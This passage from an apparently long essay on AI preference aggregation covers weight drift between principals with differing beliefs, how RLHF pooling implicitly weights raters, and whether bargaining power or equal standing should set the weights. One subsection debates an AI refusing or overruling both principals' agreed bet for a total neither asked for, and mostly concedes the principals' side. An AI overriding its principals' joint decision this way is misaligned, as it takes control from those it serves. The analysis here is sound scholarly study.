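To distinguish spurious unanimity from the genuine kind, the three economists who describe the duel propose *restricted Pareto*. This condition applies only to options for which all members agree on the probability of each outcome. If all the members are indifferent between two such options, the group must be indifferent too. The condition holds exactly when the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities. As in Harsanyi's theorem, ruling out negative weights requires a slightly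 stronger condition.

An AI of this kind still learns from its principals' accurate predictions. Suppose it starts by giving Alice's and Bob's priors equal credence. When it sees a red cake, Bayes' rule raises its credence in Alice's prior to 90 percent, just as Critch's rule would raise her weight. But the weights on the principals' utilities stay the same, so the AI cuts the cake in half. A principal who predicts well gains influence over the AI's beliefs but not over its goals. This seems a more sensible reward for good forecasting, though both principals would have preferred the bet.

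Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest a milder change. On their definition, one option dominates another if everyone affected by the choice prefers it according to their own beliefs, and there is also some single belief, which nobody has to hold, under which they would all still prefer it.

Their example of a trade that passes is a start-up that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. Its founder puts the chance of success at 90 percent but can't afford the risk. An investor who puts it at 30 percent offers to bear the possible loss in return for half the profit. The deal does not depend on their disagreement. If both put the chance at 30 percent, the investor would still expect to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 million dollars, and the founder would still want the deal.

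The cake bet fails because no single belief makes both Alice and Bob prefer it to an equal division. The earlier example of the two states and the harvest fails for the same reason. The moving weights are better than fixed equal weights for the optimistic state only if the chance of a bad harvest is below about 21 percent, and for the pessimistic state only if it is above about 37 percent.

These failures have a general explanation. Suppose that, once the AI has made its observation, everyone agrees what each available action would lead to. An AI with fixed weights then takes the action with the highest weighted sum after every possible observation. Under a shared belief, no other policy has a higher expected weighted sum, so none can be better for both principals. Moving the weights is therefore only a bet when principals disagree only about what the AI will observe, and not about what its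 actions will do. When they disagree about whether a drug or a reactor will work, a joint policy can pass the test, as the start-up did.

The AI can check the second condition without knowing anyone's actual beliefs, so a principal can't affect that part of the test by misstating its prior. But the test often gives no answer. For example, it doesn't rank the bet above halving the cake, but because both principals prefer the bet, it doesn't rank halving above the bet either.

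*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) goes further. It begins with a bet between the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson over whether a pillow had a natural or an artificial filling. Each was 90 percent sure he was right. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would spend $50 to replace the pillow, which they had to cut open to check. Each expected to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35, but together they were certain to lose the $50 spent on the new pillow.

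Their *belief-neutral* criterion evaluates everyone's prospects with the same probabilities instead of each person's own, and repeats this for every weighted average of the people's beliefs. One option is inferior to another if it yields a lower total under all of these averages. If Alice's and Bob's utilities count equally, the cake bet is inferior to halving the cake, because the bet's total is 30 under every shared belief, while halving yields 40.

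This comparison relies on equal weights. If Alice had 90 percent of the weight, her own belief would favor the bet over halving the cake, with a weighted sum of 24.6 against 20. A second version of the criterion avoids the problem by asking whether, under each shared belief, some other policy would be better for one principal and no worse for the other. For the cake, a lottery that ignores the color always does the job:

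| Shared chance of red | Bet (Alice, Bob) | Alternative | Alternative (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3, 27 | 70% all to Bob, 30% halved | 6, 27 |
| 50% | 15, 15 | Always halved | 20, 20 |
| 70% | 21, 9 | 10% all to Alice, 90% halved | 21, 18 |
| 90% | 27, 3 | 70% all to Alice, 30% halved | 27, 6 |

The bet is therefore wasteful whatever the weights are. But the best replacement differs from row to row, so the criterion can rule out the bet without determining which other policy the AI should adopt.

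It also yields no verdict when settling the disagreement could be useful. Brunnermeier and colleagues change the story so that Wilson suspects the pillow is poisonous, and removing a poisonous pillow would be worth $100 to the public. The bet still destroys value by Stiglitz's beliefs, but it creates some by Wilson's. Many disputes between states are like this one, since states that disagree about whether a danger exists usually also disagree about whether it is worth finding out.

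### Whether the AI should refuse

Alice and Bob might object that it is their cake, and that they both chose the bet knowing that they disagree and that one of them will get nothing. If the AI halves the cake, it overrules both principals for the sake of a total that neither asked it to maximize.

This is a strong reply, and the critics of unanimity concede much of it. Gilboa and colleagues argue against society citing the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, but not against the duel itself. Mongin separates the Pareto principle, which concerns what an observer should judge to be better, from democratic sovereignty, which concerns who has the right to decide. He suspects that agreement for conflicting reasons is a problem for democratic sovereignty too, but not one serious enough to call it into question. An AI working under a contract is more like an official carrying out a decision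 than an observer ranking outcomes.

Brunnermeier and colleagues call their approach "collective paternalism" and limit it to cases where a planner has evidence that someone's beliefs are distorted, for instance by overconfidence. They set aside disagreements that come from different priors. Critch's theorem is about those disagreements, so the belief-neutral criterion, as they defend it, doesn't justify an AI in overruling principals who have reasoned well from different starting points. The case for refusing is stronger if the AI can see that pride is leading two governments to each expect victory.

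A refusal might also achieve little. If the AI cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob can still agree that whoever guessed the color wrong will hand over their half. If they can't make that agreement, each has less reason to share an AI.

The reply is weaker when other people bear the loss. A gentleman who fights a duel risks his own life, but a government that accepts belief-driven weights risks the interests of its citizens, including some not yet born. The reply is also weaker when the loss is large, and permanently losing nearly all influence over the most powerful machine in the world is a much larger loss than losing one cake.

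### Limits on betting

An AI could generally carry out its principals' bets but limit how much they can lose. Blume and Easley, whose work helped explain how markets select accurate traders, later joined three other economists in making a similar case for financial markets. Their main theoretical point follows from the equation for Pareto-optimal division. Traders' relative consumption depends on which state occurs when their beliefs differ, but not when they all hold the same true beliefs, because p then cancels out. A division that is optimal by the traders' own differing beliefs can therefore never be optimal by any single belief, whatever the truth is.

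Blume and colleagues also show that if traders are equally patient and the division is optimal under the true probabilities, each trader's consumption stays above some positive minimum forever. Among equally patient traders, then, consumption falls toward zero only because of betting.

The difficulty is that nobody knows the true probabilities. Blume and colleagues give an example with two possible states and two people with logarithmic utility, each of whom gives a different state a 60 percent chance. They bet until each will have 0.6 of the good if their favored state occurs and 0.4 if it doesn't. Judged by the true probabilities, an even split is better for both only if each state has a chance between about 45 and 55 percent. Outside that range, one of them is better off with the bet. Blume and colleagues therefore simulated several restrictions, such as borrowing limits and transaction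 costs, under many possible true probabilities. They found restrictions that did better than unlimited betting under many of these probabilities. They present this as grounds for adopting a restriction that does better across a large range of them, but add that they know of no fully compelling way to judge welfare when beliefs differ.

For a shared AI, the simplest restriction would be a floor under each principal's current weight. A floor would protect the loser and could also keep the loser from leaving the agreement. Critch and Russell note that a contract with built-in bets helps only if the principals are still willing to uphold it once they know who has won. Suppose Alice and Bob are states that start with equal weights, the AI faces the quarter circle afresh every day, and each state could get 0.3 a day on its own. A state then does worse inside the agreement than outside it once its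 weight falls below about 0.24. The stubborn Bob reaches that point after fewer than 60 days on average. He might stay because he still believes in his 60 percent and expects later results to favor him. If he has come to accept that Alice was right, he has good reason to leave.

Alice should foresee this when she signs. Her long-run weight under the treaty is worth little if Bob can leave before she gets it, so she would lose less than it seems by agreeing to a floor of 0.24. Both sides still give something up by accepting the floor, since each expected to gain from unlimited drift. Limits can also protect bad forecasters. Blume and Easley found that when people can't bet on everything, markets may no longer select the traders with the most accurate beliefs, and attitudes to risk begin to affect who survives.

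### Whose probabilities the AI should use

If the principals fix the weights on their utilities, the AI still needs probabilities, and recent results show how hard it is to derive them from the principals' own, even when the principals are unsure of theirs. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considers people who find many probabilities plausible, some more than others. Earlier work had treated each probability as simply plausible or not, and a group that respected unanimous preferences could then give everyone a positive weight as long as at least one probability was plausible to all. Nakamura proves that when plausibility comes in degrees, the members must share a probability that each of them finds *most* plausible. If Alice's best guess is 50 percent and Bob's is 51, the group has to ignore one of them, however close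 the rest of their views are.

Even complete agreement on what is plausible doesn't prevent spurious unanimity. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura 2025) gives an example in which two politicians consider a reform that will give one of them 30 and the other −70, depending on events. The status quo gives both of them 0. Each considers any probability of gaining from 20 to 80 percent plausible, so neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform. Their agreement seems to be a reason for the group to withhold judgment too, even though the reform is certain to produce a total of −40. Each politician withholds judgment because he or she might be the one who gains.

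Kurata and Nakamura therefore respect shared doubts only when people want the same outcomes. The group must then take account of every combination of its members' plausible beliefs. Suppose a reform would gain both politicians 30 in one event and lose them 70 in the other. One politician puts the chance of the good event at 60 to 80 percent, the other at 20 to 30 percent. The reform is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 70 percent, so neither is ready to endorse it. A group that used only the 80 percent figure would endorse it anyway. Kurata and Nakamura's condition prevents this by requiring the group to include at least one probability between 30 and 60 percent among those it considers.

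Averaging the principals' probabilities also fails when they know different things. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Alice and Bob each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing what the other drew. Asked whether the number of white balls drawn was odd or even, each answers that it was probably odd. Someone who drew a black ball would expect the other ball to be black too and would answer even, so both must have drawn white. The number is therefore two, and the AI should reject the answer that both principals gave. If Alice and Bob heard each other's answers, they would correct themselves, which is one reason Critch's theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs.

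Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, argue that a single theorem shouldn't settle both the weights and the probabilities, because how much each person's utility counts is an ethical question and what to believe is a question about evidence. To separate the two, they use events to which people with very different beliefs still assign nearly the same probability. Two states may disagree about next year's average temperature, but both will put the chance that its tenth decimal digit is a 7 very close to one in ten. A Pareto condition that covers only gambles on such events is enough to make the group's utility function a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and it doesn't restrict the group's probabilities.

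A treaty could follow the same division by fixing the weights and letting the AI take its probabilities from whichever forecasts have proved most accurate, including the AI's own. No principal would then gain or lose weight because of how well it predicted. But each principal would have to accept that the AI will sometimes pursue that principal's interests using forecasts the principal considers wrong.

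## Weights built into AI training and system design

Most AI systems in use today have no document that mentions the weights, whereas a treaty between two states would have to mention them. Developers train language models on the judgments of many people without assigning a weight to any of them, but when those people disagree, the trained model still favors some over others.

### Pooled comparisons

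The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A *reward model* learns to score answers in a way that fits these choices, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Most reward models assume that a rater picks answer 1 over answer 2 with probability

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

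where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. This is the Bradley–Terry model. If the rewards differ by 1, raters pick the better answer 73 percent of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95 percent of the time.

Raters have different rewards in mind, but the developer fits only one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes a version in which the developer averages the raters' probabilities of picking each answer and fits the reward to that average. Each of n raters has a weight of 1/n in the average. A real dataset has these equal weights only if every rater supplies the same number of comparisons.

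Suppose two groups of 100 raters disagree about how a chatbot should answer a contested question. Each rater in the first group makes 40 comparisons and each in the second makes 10, so the first group supplies 80 percent of the data. The first group mildly prefers answer 1, by a reward of 1. The second strongly prefers answer 2, by a reward of 3. If the groups had equal weights, answer 2 would win, since

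0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1.

In the pooled data, however, answer 1 wins a share of

0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.59

of the comparisons. The fitted reward for answer 1 is therefore higher, by about 0.38, and a model that maximizes reward always gives answer 1. If each group had supplied half the data, answer 1 would have won only 39 percent of the comparisons. The result flips once the first group's share passes about 66 percent. Nobody decided that the first group should count for more. Its members just answered more questions.

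Pooling also understates strong preferences. Suppose the second group prefers answer 2 by 5 instead of 3. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a weighted sum of utilities now favors answer 2, by 1.0 to 0.8. But the second group already picked answer 2 about 95 percent of the time, so its stronger preference can add at most about 5 percentage points, and answer 1 still wins 59 percent of the pooled comparisons. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses Harsanyi's theorem, with an added condition that the group treat users symmetrically, to justify training on the sum of users' utilities. Ordinary pooled training does not generally maximize that sum, whatever weights the sum uses.

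*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) tested an even more lopsided dataset, in which the majority contributed ten times more data than the others. The reward model learned all users' shared preference for safe behavior but over-rewarded whatever the majority liked. The paper also proves that once one group's share of the data passes a threshold, the learned ranking matches that group's completely.

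The choice of answers to compare also affects which answer ranks highest. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, explain that the fitted rewards rank answers by their *Borda score*, which depends on how often each answer wins its comparisons with the others. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers x, y, z and the other 40 percent rank them y, z, x. If raters compare only x and y, x wins. If they compare every pair equally often, x wins 60 percent of its comparisons but y wins 70 percent, because everyone prefers y to z. By adding z, an inferior version of y, the developer has decided the conflict in the minority's favor.

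A developer could instead choose deliberately whom to ask for feedback. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) treats collecting feedback as a welfare decision in its own right and allocates the budget for human judgments according to how much they would improve the training data for each type of user.

### Pooling as a random draw

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work out which weights pooled training produces. They describe each answer y to a prompt x by a list of features φ(x, y), such as its length or how cautious it is. Person n's utility is

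uₙ = φ(x, y) · θₙ,

where θₙ lists how much that person cares about each feature. A person's welfare from an AI is the utility they gain compared with a coin flip between the two available answers. The designer then picks *welfare weights* wₙ that sum to 1 and looks for the AI with the highest weighted total. These are weights in Harsanyi's sense, and nothing in the data determines them.

Pooled training brings in a second set of weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, if the prompts in use resemble those in training, pooled RLHF gives everyone the same expected welfare as a simple lottery. For each prompt, the lottery draws one of the raters who judged it and copies that rater's choice. A rater's chance of being drawn is their share of the comparisons, so whoever assembles the pool of raters has already set these weights. In the example above, the lottery gives answer 1 in 59 percent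 of cases. (A developer who trains the model to maximize reward without any restraint turns the 59 percent into 100.)

Even routine data cleaning can change the weights. One of the paper's datasets, Community Alignment, contains over 200,000 judgments by more than 3,000 people in five countries. To estimate individual preferences reliably, Wojtowicz and colleagues kept only the 2,387 people with at least 20 responses. This was sensible, but a developer who trained a model on the same selection would give more than 600 people a weight of zero.

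If raters never waver and each has the same share of every prompt, the lottery becomes a *random dictatorship*, in which one person drawn at random decides. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule, because a person's report matters only when that person decides. Real raters waver, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. If the first group answered as though it preferred answer 1 by 3 instead of 1, answer 1's share would rise from 59 to 77 percent.

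Random dictatorship can also be wasteful. Suppose 99 people each gain 1 if the answer is yes, and one person gains 1,000 if it is no. Choosing "no" yields a total of 1,000. A randomly drawn person says yes 99 times out of 100, so the expected total is about 108, less than a coin toss would give. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, unless one person has all the welfare weight, some sets of preferences reduce the lottery's expected welfare to an arbitrarily small fraction of what is attainable. This holds whatever chances the lottery gives each person.

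That is a worst case. On real choices, the losses from drawing everyone with equal probability were smaller but still substantial:

| Subject of the choices | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Who should get a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language-model answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The margin is the difference between the shares of people on the two sides of a question, so an 83–17 split has a margin of 0.66. The lottery lost more welfare when people agreed less.

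### Choosing the objective openly

Designers can also write the objective down. Suppose 80 percent of users get a utility of 1 from answer 1 and 0 from answer 2, while the other 20 percent get 0 from answer 1 and 3 from answer 2. If the AI gives answer 1 with probability p and answer 2 otherwise, the groups' expected utilities are U₁ = p and U₂ = 3(1 − p).

| Objective | Best p | Best p if the second group's numbers are ten times larger |
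|---|---|---|
| Sum weighted by population, 0.8U₁ + 0.2U₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Equal weights for the groups, 0.5U₁ + 0.5U₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-off group, min(U₁, U₂) | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Product with equal exponents, U₁ · U₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product with population exponents, U₁^0.8 · U₂^0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability proportional to population | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Scaling up a group's numbers again helps it under a sum and hurts it under the worst-off rule, but doesn't change the result under the last three rules. In this simple conflict, making probabilities proportional to population gives the same result as maximizing a Nash product with the population shares as exponents.

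Kim and colleagues designed a training method that aims for such proportions. Their starting point was a near-tie. If 50.1 percent of raters prefer one answer, ordinary RLHF gives them that answer every time. Their method instead gives answer i with probability

πᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + … + s_M),

where M is the number of answers and sᵢ is the share of raters who prefer answer i to its strongest rival. With two answers, this matches the raters' shares exactly. With more, comparisons of pairs don't reveal how many people rank an answer first, but sᵢ is an upper limit on that number.

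Kim and colleagues tested the proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. Ordinary RLHF's pick beat a randomly chosen movie in 78 percent of comparisons, against 60 percent for the proportional method. But RLHF never recommended some people's favorites, while the proportional method gave every favorite at least 49 percent of the probability that strict proportionality would have given it. When they fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on the color preferences of 1,000 simulated people, that minimum fell to 9 percent, though it was again zero for a standard method. The proportional method also doesn't correct for imbalances in the pool of raters. If one group supplies more comparisons per person, the AI will weight groups by their number of comparisons rather than their number of people.

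Protecting the worst-off group requires a separate reward model for each group. The AI's policy π then maximizes

min over groups g of E[r_g] − β · D(π, π₀),

where E[r_g] is group g's expected reward and the last term is a penalty for straying too far from the original model π₀. In principle a group's size no longer matters, but Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that it still does in practice. They trained a model to write movie reviews for a majority that liked positive reviews and a minority that liked concise ones. The minority came close to parity only when it supplied about 20 percent of the data. With less, the AI's estimate of what the minority wanted was too poor to protect it. Learning the traits that the groups have in common from everyone's data improved win rates by up to 20 percent.

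Other designers use adaptive weights, which raise the weight of whichever group the AI has served badly so far. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) tested this method on the model Gemma-2B-it with questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys, and it scored highest on the paper's fairness indices. In *APPA* (2026), which covered two datasets and three model families, adaptive weights improved the result for the worst-served group by up to 28 percent over simple averaging. In most cases they also gave better overall results than a rule based only on the worst-served group. Both experiments used multiple-choice questions, and it is much harder to measure whether a group got what it wanted in a long conversation.

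A designer can also set a minimum welfare for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this is equivalent to raising some weights from wₙ to wₙ + ηₙ, where ηₙ is above zero only for people whose minimum constrains the result. On Community Alignment, the loss to everyone else came from a small number of such people.

Multiplying utilities has also had some success in training. *GTAlign* (2025) compared four rewards for an AI assistant: the user's welfare, a welfare score assigned to the model itself, a linear combination of the two, and a product. The product gave the highest social welfare, with an average improvement of 7.2 percent. A product can also break ties between sums. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) points out that in the game of Chicken, the sum may be the same whether both drivers swerve or only one does. If the outcome is worth 3 to each driver when both swerve, and 4 to one and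 2 to the other when only one does, both sums are 6, but the products are 9 and 8.

Engineers sometimes build the same rule into systems that have nothing to do with language. Hall and colleagues describe a power grid that can't carry all the electricity its solar producers generate. One common rule accepts an amount xᵢ from each producer so as to maximize

log x₁ + … + log xₙ,

which is the same as maximizing the product of the amounts. The implied weights are proportional to 1/xᵢ, so a household allowed 2 kilowatts has five times the weight of one allowed 10. A rule that minimized the total amount of wasted power would instead count every kilowatt equally.

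Sometimes the AI can avoid the conflict by giving different groups different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) compared this approach with a single lottery over answers for everyone, and tailoring the answers lost the least welfare in every group tested. This works for chatbots, but not when the groups must share one outcome, as when two states want the same island.

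### A weight of 0.95

Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, declare the weight between two principals explicitly. A client hires a wealth manager, who in turn instructs an AI to recommend a portfolio and a level of service. The AI first discards any option that breaks the law or the client's mandate, or leaves either party worse off than a reference service. From the rest it picks the one that maximizes

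λ · V_C + (1 − λ) · V_W,

where V_C is the value to the client, V_W the value to the manager and λ the client's weight.

Kurz and colleagues argue that if the client got all the weight, the manager's interests would shape the decision out of sight, through which services the manager offers and how much review each case gets. With a declared weight, a reviewer can calculate what the client gives up. If the client's weight is λ and the manager's is 1 − λ, the AI accepts a loss to the client, measured against the client's best option, only if the manager's gain is at least λ/(1 − λ) times that loss. At λ = 0.95, that ratio is 0.95/0.05, or nineteen.

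But the nineteen is in units of value, not euros. In their simulation, one unit of client value is 10 percent of the client's initial wealth and one unit of manager value is 1 percent. The manager therefore has to gain only €1.90 for each euro the client concedes. The results for four invented clients were:

| Client's situation | Client's weight | Manager's required gain per euro conceded | Client conceded | Manager gained |
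|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of a business | 0.95 | €1.90 | €0 | €0 |
| Retirement | 0.90 | €0.90 | €1,190 | €3,062 |
| Debt in a foreign currency | 0.85 | €0.57 | €2,264 | €10,381 |
| Concentrated holdings | 0.98 | €4.90 | €1,178 | €6,656 |

A euro for the manager counts for more than a euro for the client even when the client's weight is 0.90 or 0.85. The AI would therefore approve a pure transfer from the client to the manager, as long as the client stayed above the reference level. That level gave the client little protection here, because every option that met the other constraints also met it.

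Mistakes in the weight are hard to notice. When the researchers gave the AI a client weight of 0.35 instead of the agreed one, four of its eight decisions changed, but all of them still satisfied the original constraints. Kurz and colleagues propose sending a recommendation back for review whenever the client concedes anything, unless there is evidence that the score left out a benefit to the client at least as large as the concession.

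### Units and reasons

The euro gives the client and the manager a common unit of money, but not a common measure of how much that money matters to them. Raters' choices provide neither. In the Bradley–Terry model, the unit of reward depends on how consistently people choose. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulated three groups of 20 raters, two with a consistency of 85 percent and one with 80 percent. If these are the rates at which raters pick the answer their group prefers, separate reward models would make the first two groups' preferences look about 25 percent stronger than the third's, even if all three groups cared equally. The zero point of each group's reward scale is also arbitrary. This matters if the AI protects the worst-off group, because adding 5 to all of one group's rewards can change which group that is.

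*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' responses range from stable preferences to answers given with no underlying preference, and that the field has no tools yet to tell where a given response falls. A rater who picks each of two responses half the time might be indifferent or might be torn over something important, but the fitted reward is the same in both cases. Normalization could put the groups' rewards on one scale, but the designer would have to justify the choice of scale.

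The weights need a defense too. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives power to whoever sets the weights and the minimum levels of welfare. They reply that pooled training already gives such power to whoever recruits the raters, and that their method at least makes its use visible. This is a good argument for declaring the weights, but not for choosing any particular ones. Kurz and colleagues require the manager to justify the client's weight and have it authorized before the AI acts. Their model works equally well with a weight of 0.85 or 0.98, so the justification has to come from outside the model.

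## Should bargaining power or equal moral standing fix the weights?

A state that could do well alone can demand more for joining a shared AI, which is one reason to set the weights by bargaining power. The argument for equal weights is that a state's ability to do well alone has little to do with how much its people matter.

### The case for power

The argument for letting power set the weights runs as follows:

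- Nobody can force a powerful state to share an AI, so it will join only if it expects at least as much from joining as from refusing.
- If states refuse, they may race to build separate AIs, which could be disastrous for all of them.
- An agreement that gives a state much less than it could take by force may collapse after signing.
- The weights should therefore reflect what each state could get without the others.

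Critch and Russell argue that nations that can't agree on a policy for a shared AI may race to build military AIs of their own. Critch wrote the paper mainly to start research that would help prevent this. On this view, making the shared AI attractive to the stronger side is a safety measure.

To attract the stronger side, a compromise must offer at least what that side expects to get from a fight. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* compares a compromise between two value systems with a fight in which the winner takes all. On the quarter circle, if Alice has an 80 percent chance of winning, she expects 0.8 from fighting and Bob expects 0.2. An AI with equal weights offers her only 0.71, so she would rather fight.

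The danger of a race weakens her position, though. If racing has a 20 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both of them with 0, Alice expects only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from it. The AI with equal weights is then her better choice, as it is at any risk above about 12 percent. So the more dangerous the race, the less the AI has to favor the stronger side to keep that side from racing. This helps Bob only if Alice believes in the danger, and a state that is ahead may have persuaded itself that it can race safely.

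The worry about collapse is harder to answer. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a deal in which the United States and China agree to share future resources before either knows which would otherwise dominate. Once one side is confident that it could take nearly everything by breaking the deal, sanctions and a bad reputation no longer deter it. A shorter treaty with a date for renegotiation would not solve the problem, because the new terms would reflect the new balance of power. Both sides might also race to be stronger by that date.

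### What power leaves open

Suppose Alice could get 0.5 without Bob, and Bob could get 0 without Alice. Every point on the quarter circle from (0.5, 0.87) to (1, 0) is then at least as good for both as refusing. These points correspond to weights for Alice from 0.37 to 1, a range that includes both the Nash solution's weight of 0.61 and equal weights. The need for Alice's consent therefore rules out weights below 0.37, but it doesn't show that bargaining power should decide among the rest.

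The range can be very wide. In Forethought's example, the United States and China each start with 10 units of resources. Without a deal, the winner will control 10,000 units and the loser will keep 1. Forethought assumes that each state's utility is the logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. At even odds, each state values the gamble the same as a certain 100 units, while an even split gives each 5,000. Both sides prefer the even split as long as neither has more than about a 92 percent chance of winning.

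Now suppose the United States has a 90 percent chance. It values the gamble at about 4,000 certain units, so it would still accept 5,000. Nash's solution would give it about 8,850. Both agreements are feasible, but China does much worse under Nash's.

This depends heavily on how the states value resources. If utility were proportional to resources, a state with a 60 percent chance of winning would value the gamble at about 6,000 units and refuse an even split. A government that mainly wants security may have roughly logarithmic utility, but one that wants to spread its ideology as far as possible may not.

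A defender of bargaining power can reply that the two sides have to choose some point in the range, and that the stronger side can hold out for more. If the United States knows that China would accept 1,150 units, why should it stop at 5,000? The two sides might never sign a rule that divides the gains equally, even though both would benefit from it.

But holding out is risky too, and an equal division is easy to settle on. Brian Skyrms discusses experiments in which pairs of people divided a dollar and got nothing if their claims added up to more than a dollar. Almost all of them split it evenly, even when they could not talk to each other. Skyrms also shows that other conventions can be wasteful. If half of a population always claims two-thirds and the other half always claims one-third, two greedy people who meet get nothing, and everyone averages one-third instead of one-half. The mixture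 is still stable, because whichever type becomes more common does worse than the other. The experiments put people in identical positions, so they are weak evidence about a superpower and a small state, but they suggest that self-interested parties can reach an agreement without hard bargaining.

### An observer who might be anyone

If principals have equal moral standing, a principal's identity alone is no reason to favor it, so all principals should get equal weights once their utilities are measured on an agreed scale.

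In 1953 Harsanyi tried to derive equal weights from a less openly egalitarian starting point. He imagined an impartial observer who must choose between societies without knowing which member of society they will be. The observer has the same chance of being each of the n people. In 1955 Harsanyi added that the observer would take on the chosen person's tastes as well as their circumstances. An observer who maximizes expected utility therefore ranks societies by

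U₁/n + … + Uₙ/n,

which is average utility. If the only two people are Alice and Bob, the observer picks (0.71, 0.71).

Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, argues that this reasoning does not yield equal weights. The weights are the observer's chances of being each person, so equal weights require a reason for making those chances equal. Justifying equal chances on the grounds that impartiality means treating people equally assumes the equal weights that the argument was supposed to prove.

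The other answer is that the observer knows nothing about who they will be, and that someone who knows nothing should consider every possibility equally likely. The second claim is a much-disputed principle of Laplace's. Many Bayesians reject it and allow an ignorant person to start from any consistent probabilities. An observer who puts the chance of being Alice at 60 percent would choose (0.83, 0.55). If the observer instead relies on how common each person's characteristics are, the weights will usually be unequal too. Rawls, who proposed his own veil of ignorance, also saw no objective grounds for equal chances.

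Mongin also disputes Harsanyi's view that observers who knew enough psychology would all make the same comparisons between lives. In his reworking of a fable by La Fontaine, a rich, worried banker would rather be a poor, cheerful shoemaker, while the shoemaker would rather be the banker. Both can know exactly how satisfying each life is and still prefer different ones. Two impartial observers could therefore put Alice's and Bob's utilities on different scales and recommend different policies.

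As Mongin says, none of this counts against equal treatment itself, but it means that defenders of equal weights do better to state equality as a moral premise than to derive it from ignorance. Anyone who wants unequal weights must then name a relevant difference between Alice and Bob. Having more missiles doesn't seem to be one. Having a hundred times as many citizens might be, but because people should count equally rather than because power should be rewarded.

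Parties who really don't know how they will fare can sometimes settle on the same weights as Harsanyi's observer. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that deals made before anyone knows who will come out ahead tend to reflect mutual benefit instead of bargaining power. If the United States and China each have a 50 percent chance of dominating, Nash's solution and equal standing both recommend an even split. Unlike Harsanyi's observer, the two states have a selfish reason to accept it. But a country with no chance of dominating has nothing to offer in such a deal and may get nothing from it, while an observer who might turn out to be one of its citizens would care a great deal about how that country fares.

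### Threat advantage and morality by agreement

Rawls objected that bargaining rewards what he called *threat advantage*. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he denied that dividing shares by people's power to threaten could be a conception of justice at all. He thought fair terms have to cancel out the accidents that tempt people to exploit one another. A country might lead in AI because the right chip company is based there, but on Rawls's view that gives its citizens no claim to a larger share.

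In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that moral rules are the ones that self-interested people would accept in a suitable bargain. For two people, his rule of division picks the same point as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. He tried to remove threats from the bargain by requiring the parties to start from a position in which neither has gained by making the other worse off than if they had never dealt with each other.

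Gauthier's reason for this condition was partly practical. He imagined masters who free their slaves in return for a promise to keep serving, which would spare both sides the burden of coercion. Once free, the former slaves have no reason to keep the promise. Agreements may collapse when they ignore power, but also when they rest on power the stronger party no longer has. If a weak state accepted a low weight because its rival had the only advanced AI, it might not honor that weight after building its own.

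The economist Ken Binmore defends power more directly in a chapter of *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, 2008). He thinks people actually settle disputes by asking what they would accept if they didn't know who they would be, and that the habit began with sharing food. This requires weights for comparing one person's gains with another's, which people learn by copying those who do well. Binmore argues that the weights therefore evolve until a "fair" agreement gives everyone exactly what Nash's solution would have given them. He concludes that appeals to fairness that ignore "the realities of power" are doomed.

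Fairness still affects what people do when circumstances change, because the weights take time to adjust. Suppose Alice's outside option is 0.5 and the weights have settled at Nash's values of 0.61 and 0.39. A new technology then doubles what the AI can do for Alice. An AI that keeps the old weights chooses (1.91, 0.30), but Nash's solution to the new problem is (1.54, 0.64), with weights of 0.38 and 0.62. If Binmore is right, the weight people consider fair for Alice will gradually fall from 0.61 to 0.38, even though her outside option hasn't changed.

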